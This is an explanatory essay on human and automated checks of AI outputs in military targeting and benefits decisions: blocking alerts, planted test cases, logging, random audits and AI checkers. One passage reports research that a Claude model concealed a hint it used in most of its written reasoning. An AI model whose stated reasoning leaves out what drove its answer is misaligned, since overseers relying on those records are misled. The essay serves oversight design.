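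A second source helps only if it could reveal the kind of error in question. The Pentagon's new doctrine suggests that AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to confirm its accuracy. Two satellites that photograph the same wall can confirm that it exists, but neither shows who now works behind it. A business directory might, because the people who compile it get their information differently.

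A conflict between sources helps only if somebody responds to it, and experience in hospitals suggests people often don't. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety warnings. Many of those warnings were unimportant, so some of the overriding was sensible, but people who dismiss unimportant warnings all day can easily dismiss an important one.

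Warnings have a much larger effect when they block the action. In a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, some doctors who tried to order a dangerous combination of the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic received a warning that made the order almost impossible to place. They dropped the order after 57 percent of these warnings, compared with 14 percent in the group without the block. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

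Commanders reportedly overrode alerts about old records before the Minab strike. The hospital trial suggests that a block would probably have stopped more of the flagged strikes, and that some people must be able to lift it. A reasonable design would block any strike on a fixed building with an out-of-date record until a second officer, who is not responsible for the number of strikes, writes down why it should go ahead. The block should apply only to serious warnings, or staff will learn to lift it out of habit.

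### Planting errors on purpose

Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Someone reviewing the output of good software is in a similar position, because few of the results are wrong.

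To help screeners catch weapons that rarely appear, airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener whether she caught the planted one. In later laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. These experiments tested finding objects in pictures, not judging intelligence, so an agency would need to test whether the method works for its own staff.

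Planted cases also measure how good the review is. If a benefits office adds 40 fictional claims with known errors to 1,000 real ones and a reviewer catches 30, her catch rate is about 75 percent. With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 60 to 86 percent, but the estimate is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who catches 20 percent.

The errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. Catching an obvious error, such as a pink tank, would show that a reviewer is awake but not that she would notice when a barracks has become a school. A headquarters must also keep fictional targets from ever reaching an aircraft, for instance by having the software remove each one as soon as the reviewer answers. Staff may come to dismiss a strange real finding as another test, so they should have to treat every case as real until the software identifies it as a test.

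### Logs and random audits

A useful log records the data and software version behind each output, what the reviewer opened, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided. The Pentagon already requires part of this for computer code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. It treats AI-written code as unverified and requires human approval of AI changes to critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. An intelligence report written with a chatbot's help could carry the same information. The instruction isn't evidence that such records reduce errors, but the records would let investigators find other outputs with the same fault.

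Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. This can help, but a record of the model's inputs is more reliable. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint they had given it about the answer to a test question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but their written reasoning can still leave out what produced the answer.

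Logs can show, without anyone observing the reviewers, that they are approving outputs with little scrutiny. If 10 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers reject only 1 percent, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. Very short review times are also evidence of this, since nobody can study a building's surroundings in 20 seconds.

An agency can estimate how many outputs are wrong by thoroughly investigating a random sample of cases. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An agency that finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 cases without an error.

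The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they miss half, a clean audit of 300 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 2 percent. They also have to check the output against a source other than the database that produced it. An overall result can also hide a high error rate in one group of cases. If only 30 of the 300 cases come from towns, the error rate in towns could still be nearly 10 percent.

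American states already audit food assistance by re-examining random samples of cases, and federal reviewers check some of the results. The states also sample refusals and terminations, which can reveal some of the wrongly rejected households that an error rate based on payments leaves out. Auditors could check a tool like Michigan's the same way, with separate samples of the cases it flagged and those it passed.

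An organisation can audit a system and still not act on what it finds. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, the Israeli army drew a random sample, learned that about one name in ten was wrong, and treated 90 percent accuracy as good enough. An organisation can make it less likely that it will excuse a bad result by deciding before the audit what error rate will make it stop using the system.

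### A second AI as the checker

Software can check every output without tiring, which no audit team could do. How much it helps depends mostly on what it checks against. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 findings are wrong, 60 because of faulty records and 40 because of mistakes in the analysis. A second AI that reads the same records and catches 80 percent of the analysis errors removes 32 of them. The error rate falls only from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, because all 60 errors from faulty records remain. If the second AI also had an independent source that let it catch 80 percent of those, the rate would fall to 2 percent.

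Using a model from another company doesn't make the checker independent. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had made them. Current models are newer, but they still learn from much of the same text.

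An automated checker that compares a building's coordinates with a list of schools has a definite question to answer and something to compare with. If it is instead asked whether a finished report sounds right, it has neither, and fluent text may mislead it as easily as it misleads people. The agency can test the checker by planting errors, as it would test a person.

### What these checks cost in speed

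Commanders can object that such review takes up the time they bought the software to save. In May 2026 testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) presented faster targeting in the Iran campaign as proof that the Pentagon's approach works. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates closer attention to military AI, accepts that the case for speed is serious. Defense Secretary Hegseth went further in January, saying that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

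The usual reply is that an organisation can reserve the slow checks for decisions it can't reverse. An analyst can correct a mislabelled truck the next day, so she doesn't need a second source for every truck on the map, but a strike can't be undone. The headquarters can also run the thorough check after the commander has chosen the targets, so that nobody spends two hours on candidates he would have rejected. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day, two-hour checks would take 680 hours of work a day, or 57 people on twelve-hour shifts. That is a small number for a platform with more than 100,000 users, though trained targeting staff are scarce.

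Some irreversible decisions, such as a strike on a mobile launcher, are too urgent to wait for human review. Commanders need an exemption for these cases, with limits set in advance. They will use it too often if they can call any target urgent, so the software should log every use and auditors should check a sample. If half the "urgent" targets turn out to be buildings that have stood for twenty years, the command is using the exemption to avoid review.

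Agencies can also misjudge which of their decisions are reversible. A benefits office can correct its accounts by paying money it wrongly withheld, but the claimant may have lost her flat while she waited, and the late payment won't get it back. The office should therefore treat stopping a payment that someone needs for rent or food as irreversible.
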